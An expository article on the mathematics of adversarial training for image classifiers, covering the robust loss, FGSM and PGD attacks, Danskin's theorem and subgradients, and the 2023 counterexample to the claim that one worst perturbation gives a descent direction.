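# Gradients of the worst-case loss in adversarial training: how they are computed and when stochastic gradient descent converges

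## The worst-case loss and the two nested problems behind it

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to give the same answers when its inputs are deliberately changed by small amounts. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its average error on a set of examples. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters each example, within fixed limits, to make the model's error as large as possible. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the altered examples, so the attack's optimisation problem is nested inside the training problem.

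In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the weakness that adversarial training addresses. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network misclassify it, and called the altered images adversarial examples. For every network they studied, they found changes that people can hardly see. Random noise does far less harm. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable but still left 51% of the answers correct, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none correct. Training on randomly disturbed inputs is therefore a poor defence, and the objective has to contain a maximum over possible changes to the input.

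### The robust loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on parameters θ, and a neural network can have millions of them. A loss function ℓ(θ, x, y) compares the classifier's output with the correct label y. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives y a high probability and large when it is confidently wrong. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make the average loss over n training examples small.

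Now let an adversary add a perturbation δ to the input, of size at most r, the radius. Most papers measure size by the largest change to any single pixel, and Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, also spell out that the result must remain a valid image. The robust loss is the average of the worst losses that the adversary can cause:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) : ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r }

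*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) organised the subject around this objective. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation for a fixed θ, which is the same task as attacking the model. Each example has its own maximum, so an attack can treat the examples one at a time. The outer problem is to choose θ so that F(θ) is small. If F(θ) is close to zero, no permitted perturbation does much harm to the training examples, however an attacker searches for one.

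### Why a maximum makes the gradient unclear

Stochastic gradient descent is the standard method for the outer problem. A function's gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest, so a small step against the gradient lowers the function. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) describes minimizing an average over many examples, with each step using the gradient from only one example or a small random batch. This sampled gradient is noisy but equals the full gradient on average, so the noise tends to cancel over many steps.

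This recipe requires computing the gradient for a single example. Let δ⋆(θ) be the worst perturbation of that example, so that its contribution to the robust loss is ℓ(θ, x + δ⋆(θ), y). Changing θ changes the loss at a fixed perturbation and can also change which perturbation is worst. The chain rule gives a term for each effect. The second term needs the derivative of δ⋆(θ), which an attack algorithm does not compute and which may not exist.

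A toy case shows why, with a single number θ, a loss θδ, and perturbations δ between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is +1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so the robust loss is F(θ) = |θ|. The loss is smooth in θ for each fixed δ, but the worst perturbation jumps at θ = 0 and the robust loss has a kink there. Danskin's theorem (1966) gives conditions under which the second term drops out.

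### The training loop

In practice people leave the second term out. One round of adversarial training runs as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of examples at random from the training set.
2. Hold θ fixed and run an attack on each example, which returns a perturbation δ̂ᵢ.
3. Compute the gradient of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ, treating δ̂ᵢ as a constant, and average over the batch.
4. Subtract α times this average from θ, where α is the step size, and begin again with the new θ.

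Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that it is not obvious in advance that this direction lowers the robust loss. The attack in the second step can also introduce an error that, unlike sampling noise, does not cancel over many batches. If the attack keeps missing the worst perturbation, it can push the gradient the same way every time. The gradient bias is the difference between the gradient at the perturbation the attack found and the true gradient of the robust loss.

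The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss near x by its linear approximation, ℓ(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y), where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. If each pixel may move by at most r, the approximation is largest when every pixel moves by the full r in the direction that raises the loss:

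δ̂ = r · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x, y))

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, FGSM finds the true worst perturbation, and the maximum has a closed form. With labels y = ±1, the worst loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(r‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attack thus subtracts r‖w‖₁ from the margin by which the model gets the example right. This can be devastating: with r = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The formula is still in use as a test case for theory. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) relies on the fact that this robust loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and that a training step follows a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the graph from below. Subgradients are necessary because ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever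 a weight is zero. Even the easiest robust loss is not differentiable everywhere.

On a neural network the linear approximation fails once r is large enough for the loss to bend. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δᵏ⁺¹ = Π(δᵏ + β · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ, x + δᵏ, y)))

Here β is the attack's step size, and the projection Π moves any perturbation outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. When r limits each pixel separately, Π clips every coordinate to the range from −r to r. The attack increases the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the allowed set. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with r = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used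 seven steps of size 2 with r = 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255. With seven attack steps, each training update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

Neither attack is sure to find the worst perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved that finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. No efficient method can therefore work for all such networks unless P = NP. They avoided the difficulty by replacing the fixed radius with a penalty, weighted by γ, for moving an input. Attacks also fall short in experiments. The larger CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD classified 50.0% of test images correctly under that attack, but 45.8% under a 20-step version,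 so the shorter attack had missed harmful perturbations on some images. When trained against FGSM instead, the same architecture reached 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. Liang and colleagues note that practitioners generally stop the attack early rather than try to solve the inner problem fully, and they warn that the resulting gradient can be misleading if the perturbation is far from the worst.

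### Terms from optimisation

Theorems about this loop rest on a small stock of definitions. For a function f and any two points u and v:

- f is smooth if its gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖. The smoothness constant L caps the curvature and rules out kinks.
- f is convex if the straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph, as in a bowl. It is concave if the same holds upside down, as in a dome.
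- f is strongly concave if f(u) + (μ/2)‖u‖² is still concave for some μ > 0. The dome then curves downwards everywhere by at least μ and has exactly one highest point.
- The condition number is κ = L/μ. At κ = 1 the dome is perfectly round. At κ = 1,000 it can be a long ridge, steep across and nearly flat along the top, and the number of steps that plain gradient ascent needs grows in proportion to κ.
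- A stationary point is one where the gradient is zero, and an ε-stationary point is one where the gradient norm is at most ε. Peaks, valley floors and saddles all qualify.

Stationary points matter because they are often the best one can hope to find. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024) explain in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* that no method can, in general, find a reasonable approximation to the global minimum of such a max-function, since the function may be neither convex nor smooth.

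The definition of a nearly stationary point has to change for functions with kinks. The slope of |θ| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a point can be arbitrarily close to the minimum and still not count as nearly stationary. Lin and colleagues therefore work with weakly convex functions, which become convex when a large enough multiple of the squared norm is added. They measure the gradient of such a function's Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the function whose value at θ is the minimum over w of F(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ), for a suitably small λ > 0. With λ = 1, the envelope of |θ| is θ²/2 near the kink, so its gradient shrinks to zero as θ does.

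### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

Papers on adversarial training report small errors of several kinds, and a small value of one need not make the others small.

The inner gap, η, is the true maximum loss minus the loss at the perturbation the attack found, so it measures the attack's error. The norm of the outer gradient, ‖∇F(θ)‖, measures how close the parameters are to a stationary point of the robust loss. The difference F(θ) − min F measures how much better parameters could still reduce the robust loss.

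An attack can come close to the maximum loss and still give a gradient with the wrong sign. In the toy case with loss θδ, suppose that θ = 0.01 and the attack returns δ = −1. The true maximum is 0.01 and the attack reaches −0.01, so the inner gap is only 0.02. The robust loss is only 0.01 above its minimum, but its gradient is +1, so the outer gradient norm is 1. The gradient at the perturbation found is −1, so a descent step would increase θ, moving it away from the minimum.

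Smoothness of F removes part of the trouble. Garrigos and Gower prove that a smooth function satisfies ‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(F(θ) − min F), so parameters that are nearly optimal are also nearly stationary. The converse fails, because a function can be flat far above its minimum. It holds under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PŁ condition, which requires

F(θ) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖² / (2μ)

at every θ for some μ > 0. Strong convexity implies this condition, but the condition does not even imply convexity, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also stresses. The function t² + 3 sin²t, for instance, is wavy but has no stationary point other than its minimum. One can impose the same condition on the inner problem, with the signs reversed.

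An analysis of the attack alone can bound η. If F is convex, as in adversarial logistic regression, or satisfies the PŁ condition, theorems can bound F(θ) − min F. For neural networks, F is not convex in θ, and the usual theorem bounds the outer gradient norm. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) give a typical one in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They assume that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation and bound the average of ‖∇F(θ)‖² over T training steps by the sum of a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and a term proportional to the error they allow the attack, which further training does not reduce. Because the bound is on an average, it guarantees only that some of the parameters visited during training are nearly stationary, and the last ones may not be.

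None of these bounds implies that min F is small, so a training run can solve the outer problem well and still produce a useless classifier. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity gave every input the same label when trained against PGD.

Papers in this literature use the same symbols for different quantities, especially ε and η. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025), which treats a related min-max problem, uses ε for the permitted inner gap, while most papers on attacks use it for the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues use η for the perturbation. From here on, r is the radius, η is the inner gap, α is the outer step size and ε is the tolerance for stationarity. The table matches these symbols to the ones used in the papers.

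| Source | Radius (r) | Error allowed to the attack (η) | Outer step size (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | ε | no symbol | no symbol |
| Sinha and colleagues | ε | ε | α |
| Wang and colleagues | ε | δ | η |
| Lin and colleagues | no symbol | no symbol | η with a subscript |
| *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* | no symbol | ε | η |

Researchers studying the theory of adversarial training have had to address three questions. The first is whether the gradient at a worst perturbation is the gradient of the robust loss, or at least gives a direction that lowers it. The second is how the inner gap η left by an inexact attack biases the gradient, and how much of that bias remains in the final parameters. The third is how many attack steps and training steps it takes to reach an ε-stationary point.

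## 1966: Danskin's theorem and the gradient at the worst perturbation

The theorem that justifies the training loop comes from military planning. Danskin (1967), in *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems*, recalled a problem he had met at the RAND Corporation around 1951. One side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities, and the other observes the distribution before aiming its missiles. The defender wants the distribution that leaves the most value standing after the best possible attack, so the problem is to maximise a minimum. In a 1966 paper, Danskin pointed out that this is not a game in the usual sense, because the defences stand "in concrete" long before the battle and the attacker knows exactly what they are. To solve such problems, he needed what he called a new kind of derivative.

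Adversarial training has the same order of moves, θ first and then the perturbation, with the signs reversed.

### Statement of the theorem

Take a single training example and write g(θ, δ) = ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) for its loss, S for the set of allowed perturbations and φ(θ) for the largest value of g(θ, δ) over S. The robust loss F is the average of these functions φ over the training set. The theorem has three conditions:

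- S is non-empty and compact, which for perturbations of finitely many pixels means closed and bounded.
- g is continuous, and for each fixed δ it is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇g(θ, δ), taken with respect to θ, is continuous in θ and δ jointly.

The directional derivative of φ at θ in a direction h is the rate at which φ changes when θ begins to move along h:

φ′(θ; h) = lim (φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)) / t, as t shrinks to 0 through positive values.

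Because t stays positive, this derivative is one-sided. The function |θ| has one at zero in both directions, and both equal 1, although it has no ordinary derivative there. Let S⋆(θ) be the set of all worst perturbations at θ. Danskin's theorem is that φ has a directional derivative in every direction and that

φ′(θ; h) = max { h·∇g(θ, δ) : δ in S⋆(θ) }.

Cevher (2023) gives the theorem with all these conditions in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*. The version in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues' paper omits the condition that g is continuous in δ, without which a worst perturbation might not exist.

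### Why the movement of the worst perturbation drops out

Yu (2012), in *The Differentiability of the Upper Envelop*, writes out a full proof, which traps the quotient in the definition between two bounds.

For the lower bound, let δ⋆ be any worst perturbation at θ. It is still allowed at θ + th, though it may no longer be the worst, so φ(θ + th) ≥ g(θ + th, δ⋆). Since φ(θ) = g(θ, δ⋆), the quotient is at least (g(θ + th, δ⋆) − g(θ, δ⋆)) / t, which tends to h·∇g(θ, δ⋆). This bound holds for every δ⋆ in S⋆(θ), including the one with the largest slope.

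For the upper bound, let δₜ be a worst perturbation at θ + th. It is allowed at θ too, so φ(θ) ≥ g(θ, δₜ), and

φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) ≤ g(θ + th, δₜ) − g(θ, δₜ).

By the mean value theorem, the right-hand side is t times the slope of g along h at some point between θ and θ + th, with the perturbation fixed at δₜ. Because S is compact, some sequence of the δₜ converges to a limit in S as t shrinks to 0, and because g is continuous, that limit is a worst perturbation at θ. The gradient is jointly continuous, so the slopes along this sequence converge to the slope at θ under the limiting perturbation, which is at most the maximum in the theorem.

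Each bound compares the loss at two parameter values under the same perturbation. The proof therefore doesn't use the derivative of δ⋆(θ), which appears in the second term of the chain rule, and it holds even where that derivative does not exist.

Where the worst perturbation moves smoothly, we can also see directly why the second term vanishes. The term is the product of the perturbation's rate of change and the gradient of the loss in δ. *On the Theory of Max-Min* (Propoi, 1977) goes through the possible cases. If the worst perturbation lies inside S, the gradient is zero, as at any interior maximum. If it lies on a smooth part of the boundary, it can only move along the boundary, while the gradient points outwards at right angles to it, so the product is again zero. If it lies at a corner of S, it may not move at all, in which case the product is also zero.

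A small example shows how much error comes from holding the worst perturbation fixed as θ changes. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with θ and δ both between −2 and 2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 1, φ has slope 1, and so does g in θ with δ held at 1. After a step to θ = 1.1, the worst-case loss is 0.605, while the old perturbation gives 0.6. The difference of 0.005 is half the square of the step, so a step ten times smaller reduces it a hundredfold. The change in the worst perturbation still affects the curvature of φ, because g is linear in θ for fixed δ while φ is quadratic. Bounding how fast the gradient of φ changes therefore requires a further assumption, such as strong concavity in δ.

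The function φ can have a derivative even where the worst perturbation δ⋆ changes infinitely fast with θ. For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ⁴/4 and both variables lie between −1 and 1, then δ⋆ is the cube root of θ, whose derivative is infinite at zero. The derivative of φ at zero still exists and equals 0, the value of δ⋆ there. Propoi gave a similar example.

### One worst perturbation, and a linear classifier in numbers

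If S⋆(θ) contains a single perturbation δ⋆, the maximum in the theorem runs over one element, and φ′(θ; h) = h·∇g(θ, δ⋆) for every h. The slope along −h is then the negative of the slope along h, so there is no kink. The function φ is differentiable at θ, with gradient

∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ⋆).

The training loop computes this gradient in its third step, provided that the attack has found δ⋆. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) describes the computation as treating the worst perturbation as a stand-alone vector and ignoring its dependence on the parameters.

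Logistic regression allows a check by hand because its robust loss has a closed form. With weights w = (2, −1), no offset, an input x = (1, 1) with label y = +1, and a radius r = 0.1 on each coordinate, the margin is w·x = 2 − 1 = 1. The adversary lowers it most by moving each coordinate 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1). At the perturbed input (0.9, 1.1), the margin falls to 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, and the loss rises from log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.313 to log(1 + e⁻⁰·⁷) ≈ 0.403.

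The first way to compute the gradient is Danskin's. Freeze the perturbed input x′ = (0.9, 1.1) and differentiate the ordinary loss log(1 + exp(−w·x′)) with respect to w. The result is −p·x′, where p = 1/(1 + e⁰·⁷) ≈ 0.332 is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label:

−0.332 · (0.9, 1.1) ≈ (−0.299, −0.365).

The second way ignores the attack and differentiates the closed form log(1 + exp(r‖w‖₁ − w·x)). Its gradient is p·(r·sign(w) − x), and with r·sign(w) = (0.1, −0.1) this becomes

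0.332 · (0.1 − 1, −0.1 − 1) = 0.332 · (−0.9, −1.1) ≈ (−0.299, −0.365).

The two agree, and a direct test agrees with them. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.01 lowers the robust loss by 0.00298, compared with 0.00299 predicted from the gradient. Ordinary training on the clean input would give the gradient (−0.269, −0.269), which raises both weights equally. The robust gradient raises the negative weight faster than the positive one because the extra term r·sign(w) pulls each weight towards zero.

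In this example the worst perturbation is at a corner of a square and stays there when w changes slightly. If the adversary's limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the worst choice is −r·w/‖w‖, which rotates with w. As it rotates, it moves at right angles to w, while the loss increases fastest in the direction of −w, so the second term is zero here too. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) analyzed this case in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*. The robust loss is log(1 + exp(r‖w‖ − y(w·x))), which is differentiable everywhere except at w = 0. Their bound on its curvature contains a term proportional to r/‖w‖, so the guarantee of smoothness weakens as the weights approach zero.

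### Several worst perturbations

Kinks are more common when the limit applies to each coordinate. If the weights in the example are changed to w = (2, 0), the second coordinate no longer affects the output, so every perturbation (−0.1, δ₂) with δ₂ between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally bad. The margin is 1.8 and p is about 0.142. The gradients at these perturbations all have first component −0.128, but the second component ranges from −0.156 to −0.128. By Danskin's formula, the loss falls at a rate of 0.128 when the second weight rises from zero and climbs at a rate of 0.156 when it drops below zero, so no single gradient gives both rates.

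For convex functions the right object is a set. The subdifferential of φ at θ consists of all its subgradients there, the vectors v with φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) + v·(u − θ) for all u. If g is convex in θ for each δ, the gradient at any single worst perturbation δ⋆ is a subgradient, as one line shows:

φ(u) ≥ g(u, δ⋆) ≥ g(θ, δ⋆) + ∇g(θ, δ⋆)·(u − θ) = φ(θ) + ∇g(θ, δ⋆)·(u − θ).

Weighted averages of subgradients are also subgradients, so the subdifferential contains the convex hull of these gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. It contains nothing else, which is harder to prove. This version of the theorem goes back to Bertsekas's MIT doctoral thesis, *Control of uncertain systems with a set-membership description of the uncertainty* (1971), and also covers functions g that are convex but not differentiable. In the example with w = (2, 0), the subdifferential is the segment from (−0.128,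 −0.156) to (−0.128, −0.128).

Charles and colleagues used this version to treat adversarial training of a linear classifier as a subgradient method. They state it without requiring convexity, in which case a subgradient may not exist, but the logistic loss they study is convex. If some linear classifier separates the training data with a margin γ greater than r, gradient descent with exact worst perturbations reduces the robust loss at a rate of about (ln t)²/t after t steps. It reaches a margin of r in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − r), while gradient descent on clean data can need exponentially many.

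The loss of a neural network is not convex in θ, so a subgradient in the sense above may not exist, even where φ is smooth. *Generalized gradients and applications* (Clarke, 1975) introduced a substitute that requires only that the function be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its changes near each point are at most proportional to the distance moved. The Clarke subdifferential at θ is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching θ. Clarke also proved a theorem about maxima that unifies and extends Danskin's. Under Danskin's conditions, the Clarke subdifferential of φ is the convex hull of the gradients ∇g(θ, δ) over all worst perturbations δ, the same form as in the convex case.

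If g is smooth in θ with constant L, this follows from the convex version. Adding (L/2)‖θ‖² to g makes it convex in θ for every δ, so φ plus the same term is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex. Bertsekas's version gives the subdifferential of that sum, and subtracting Lθ from each element gives the subdifferential of φ. The same argument shows that φ is weakly convex, which Lin and colleagues need for their Moreau envelope.

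The set also gives a test for stationarity, since it contains zero exactly when no direction lowers φ to first order. Propoi's example is g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)² with both variables between −1 and 1. The loss grows with the distance between θ and δ, so δ = −1 is worst for positive θ, δ = 1 is worst for negative θ, and φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)². At the minimum, θ = 0, both values of δ are worst, with gradients 2 and −2. Neither gradient is zero, but the hull from −2 to 2 contains zero. (Whether the gradient at one worst perturbation gives a descent direction was in dispute from 2017 to 2023.) Propoi used the example to show that the worst δ must jump as θ varies. If δ depended continuously on θ, the two would be equal somewhere and the loss there would be 0, but the adversary can always get a loss of at least 1.

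### Differentiable almost everywhere

Kinks of this kind occur only on a set of parameters of measure zero, so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution lands on one with probability zero. On any bounded region of parameters, the slopes of all the functions g(·, δ) share a common bound M, because S is compact and the gradient is continuous. Their maximum φ therefore changes by at most M times the distance moved, which makes it locally Lipschitz. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable except on a set of measure zero. The robust loss F is a finite average of such functions, so it is also differentiable almost everywhere.

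At a point where φ is differentiable, there may be several worst perturbations, but they all give the same gradient. Yu's proof requires neither compactness nor continuity in δ. Let δ⋆ be any worst perturbation at θ. The difference φ(u) − g(u, δ⋆) is never negative and equals zero at u = θ. It therefore has a minimum there, so its gradient is zero and ∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ⋆). For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ² with δ between −1 and 1, then for positive θ both endpoints are worst perturbations, and both give a gradient of 1. At almost every θ, then, an attack that finds one exact maximiser gives the gradient of φ, however it breaks ties.

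Yu also proves a result of the economists Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal that extends this from points to paths. If θ moves along a straight line and we choose any worst perturbation at each point, integrating the slopes of g along the line gives the exact change in φ. For example, as θ goes from −1 to 2, the slope of |θ| is −1 over a length of 1 and +1 over a length of 2, so the total change is 1, which equals |2| − |−1|.

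Kinks can still matter in training, because minimising a maximum tends to push the largest value down until it ties with another. In both |θ| and Propoi's example, the minimum lies exactly on the kink. Gradient descent on |θ| with a step size of 0.1, starting from θ = 0.05, alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. It never lands on the kink, so every gradient it uses is correct, but it does not converge. A shrinking step size fixes this. *Semismooth and Semiconvex Functions In Constrained Optimization* adds that a maximum over a compact family of continuously differentiable functions is semismooth, which means that the gradients just beside a kink approach the correct one-sided slope.

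### Which conditions a ReLU network trained with PGD breaks

The theorem's compactness condition holds for a ReLU network because the allowed set is a closed ball, possibly restricted to valid pixel values. The loss is also continuous, as the theorem requires, because a network built from ReLUs and max-pooling (a unit that outputs the largest of its inputs) is continuous, but its gradient is discontinuous at some points. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that these points have measure zero, so training will not encounter them in practice.

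That argument holds for points drawn at random, but the adversary chooses δ to maximize the loss. Consider the loss 1 − ReLU(θ − δ) − ReLU(δ − θ), which equals 1 − |θ − δ|, with both variables between −1 and 1. For every θ, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, exactly on the kink. The worst-case loss is therefore always 1 and its gradient is 0, but the gradient of the loss at fixed δ is −1 on one side of the kink and +1 on the other. If an attack misses the maximum by 0.001, the resulting gradient is −1 or +1 instead of 0. According to *Generalized directional derivatives and subgradients of nonconvex functions*, Clarke later extended his calculus to maxima of functions that are only locally Lipschitz. In such cases the convex hull still contains the true subdifferential but can be much larger. Here the hull is the interval from −1 to 1, which does not help in choosing a step.

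It is harder to judge whether the worst perturbation is unique. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were very similar. An exact tie for the highest loss is unlikely, and without one the gradient of φ exists if the loss is differentiable there. But when two maxima nearly tie, a small change in θ can change which one is highest and make the gradient jump. Cao and colleagues bound this jump for losses with Lipschitz gradients. Two allowed perturbations are never further apart than a multiple of r, so the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved in θ, plus a term proportional to r that does not shrink as the steps get smaller.

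Adversarial training most seriously violates the theorem's assumption of exact maximisation. PGD finds a local maximum at best, and finding the global one is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Mądry and colleagues proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set S′ around the perturbation PGD finds, chosen so that this perturbation is the worst in S′. The gradient is then correct for the worst loss over S′. But S′ depends on where the attack ended and changes with each new attack, so successive steps may lower different functions, none of which needs to equal the robust loss. As further support, they reported that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. However, they measured that loss with the attack used for training, which can only underestimate F, and their FGSM-trained network shows that the underestimate can be large.

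Danskin's theorem covers only exact maximisers, but its conditions also imply a weak result for near-maximisers. If the worst perturbation δ⋆ is unique and the inner gap η goes to zero while θ stays fixed, the perturbations found converge to δ⋆, since S is compact, and their gradients converge to ∇φ(θ). This result gives no rate of convergence, and for a given η the gradient bias can be as large as the largest difference between gradients on S, unless a further condition, such as strong concavity in δ, bounds the distance from δ⋆ in terms of η.

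## 2017 to 2023: whether one worst perturbation gives a descent direction

Danskin's formula for the slope of the worst-case loss φ involves every worst perturbation of an example, but an attack returns only one. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary stating that one worst perturbation is enough to give a descent direction for φ. This corollary was the usual justification for the training loop until *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved it with a counterexample.

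### The corollary and the error in its proof

Let δ̄ be any worst perturbation at θ, and let a = ∇g(θ, δ̄) be the gradient of the loss there. The corollary says that if a is not zero, then −a is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along −a lowers the worst-case loss. The proof puts h = a into Danskin's formula. Because δ̄ is one of the perturbations in S⋆(θ), the maximum is at least as large as the term for δ̄:

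φ′(θ; a) = max { a·∇g(θ, δ) : δ in S⋆(θ) } ≥ a·a = ‖a‖² > 0.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that −a is a descent direction. The inequality is correct, but it concerns a step along +a. It proves that φ rises when θ moves with the gradient, whereas training moves θ against it. For a differentiable function the two slopes are negatives of each other. At a kink they need not be, because directional derivatives are one-sided. For the direction that training uses, Danskin's formula gives

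φ′(θ; −a) = −min { a·∇g(θ, δ) : δ in S⋆(θ) }.

This slope is negative exactly when a has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst perturbation. The proof gives a lower bound on the largest of these inner products, but the conclusion requires a lower bound on the smallest. If there is only one worst perturbation, the largest and smallest inner products are equal, so the corollary holds.

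The one-line argument does work for a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attacks on a model's inputs and parameters, considers the smallest loss over a set of perturbations. Its slope along −a is the minimum of −a·∇g over the minimisers. This is at most −‖a‖² because a is the gradient at one of them, so −a is a descent direction whenever a is not zero. Lowering one of several tied losses is enough to lower their minimum, but lowering their maximum requires lowering all of them.

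Other papers repeated the corollary. *TEAM* (2020), which introduces an attack based on Taylor expansion, cites Danskin's theorem for the claim that gradients at inner maximisers are descent directions. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) calls the theorem the theoretical foundation of adversarial training and applies the same method to an adversary that chooses a probability distribution over perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes a weaker claim. It uses the version of the theorem for convex losses and correctly concludes only that the gradient at a maximiser belongs to the subdifferential.

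### Counterexamples

Cevher (2023), a co-author of the 2023 paper, gives a counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. It uses the earlier toy loss θδ, whose worst case is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a worst perturbation. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, and according to the corollary a step in the direction −1 should lower |θ|. But a step in either direction raises |θ|.

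The corollary also fails at points that, unlike θ = 0, are not minima. Suppose that two perturbations tie for the highest loss and that their gradients are a = (1, 0.5) and b = (−2, 0.5). Their inner product is −2 + 0.25 = −1.75. A step along −a lowers the loss at the first perturbation at a rate of ‖a‖² = 1.25 but raises the loss at the second at a rate of 1.75. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises at a rate of 1.75. A step along −b raises it at the same rate. The direction (0, −1) lowers both losses at a rate of 0.5, so the point is neither a minimum nor a stationary point.

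If the two losses are linear in θ, a step along −a raises φ for every step size α, so smaller steps do not prevent the increase. Latorre and colleagues stress that their own counterexample has this property.

The same thing can happen in logistic regression with an ordinary PGD attack. With the same weights w = (2, 0) and radius 0.1, every perturbation (−0.1, δ₂) is again equally bad. Suppose the input is now x = (0.15, 0), with label +1. PGD pushes the first coordinate of the perturbation to −0.1 and leaves the second at its random starting value, because the gradient in that coordinate is zero. The training step adds a positive multiple of the perturbed input, (0.05, δ₂), to the weights.

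Near these weights the robust loss is log(1 + exp(0.1|w₂| − 0.05w₁)). Increasing w₁ lowers it, but moving w₂ away from zero raises it. The second effect is larger when 0.1|δ₂| exceeds 0.05², that is, when |δ₂| > 0.025. This happens three times out of four if the starting point is uniformly random. For example, with δ₂ = 0.1 and α = 1, the robust loss increases from 0.6444 to 0.6461, although the attack has found an exact worst perturbation.

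### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several worst perturbations at once to look for the direction in which φ falls fastest. That direction is −v, where v is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients at the worst perturbations.

To see why, let u be any other vector in the hull. The hull contains the segment from v to u, and no point on that segment is closer to the origin than v, so v·(u − v) ≥ 0 and therefore v·u ≥ ‖v‖². By Danskin's formula, φ falls along −v at a rate of at least ‖v‖², or ‖v‖ per unit of distance. No direction gives a steeper descent, because the slope along a unit vector h is at least h·v, which is never below −‖v‖. If v is zero, θ is stationary.

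In practice, an algorithm cannot list all the worst perturbations because there may be infinitely many. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to natural language processing, describes the approximation, which collects a finite number M of adversarial examples, computes the gradient at each, and combines the gradients using the best non-negative weights that add up to 1.

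For a and b above, the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give v = (0, 0.5) and the direction (0, −1). A plain average of the two gradients, (−0.5, 0.5), would not have been enough, because a step against it still raises the loss at the first perturbation at a rate of 0.25. Finding the weights takes little computation even for a network with millions of parameters, since they depend only on the inner products between the M gradients. Most of the computation goes into the attacks. With seven-step PGD, ten perturbations per example would take 80 gradient computations per update instead of eight.

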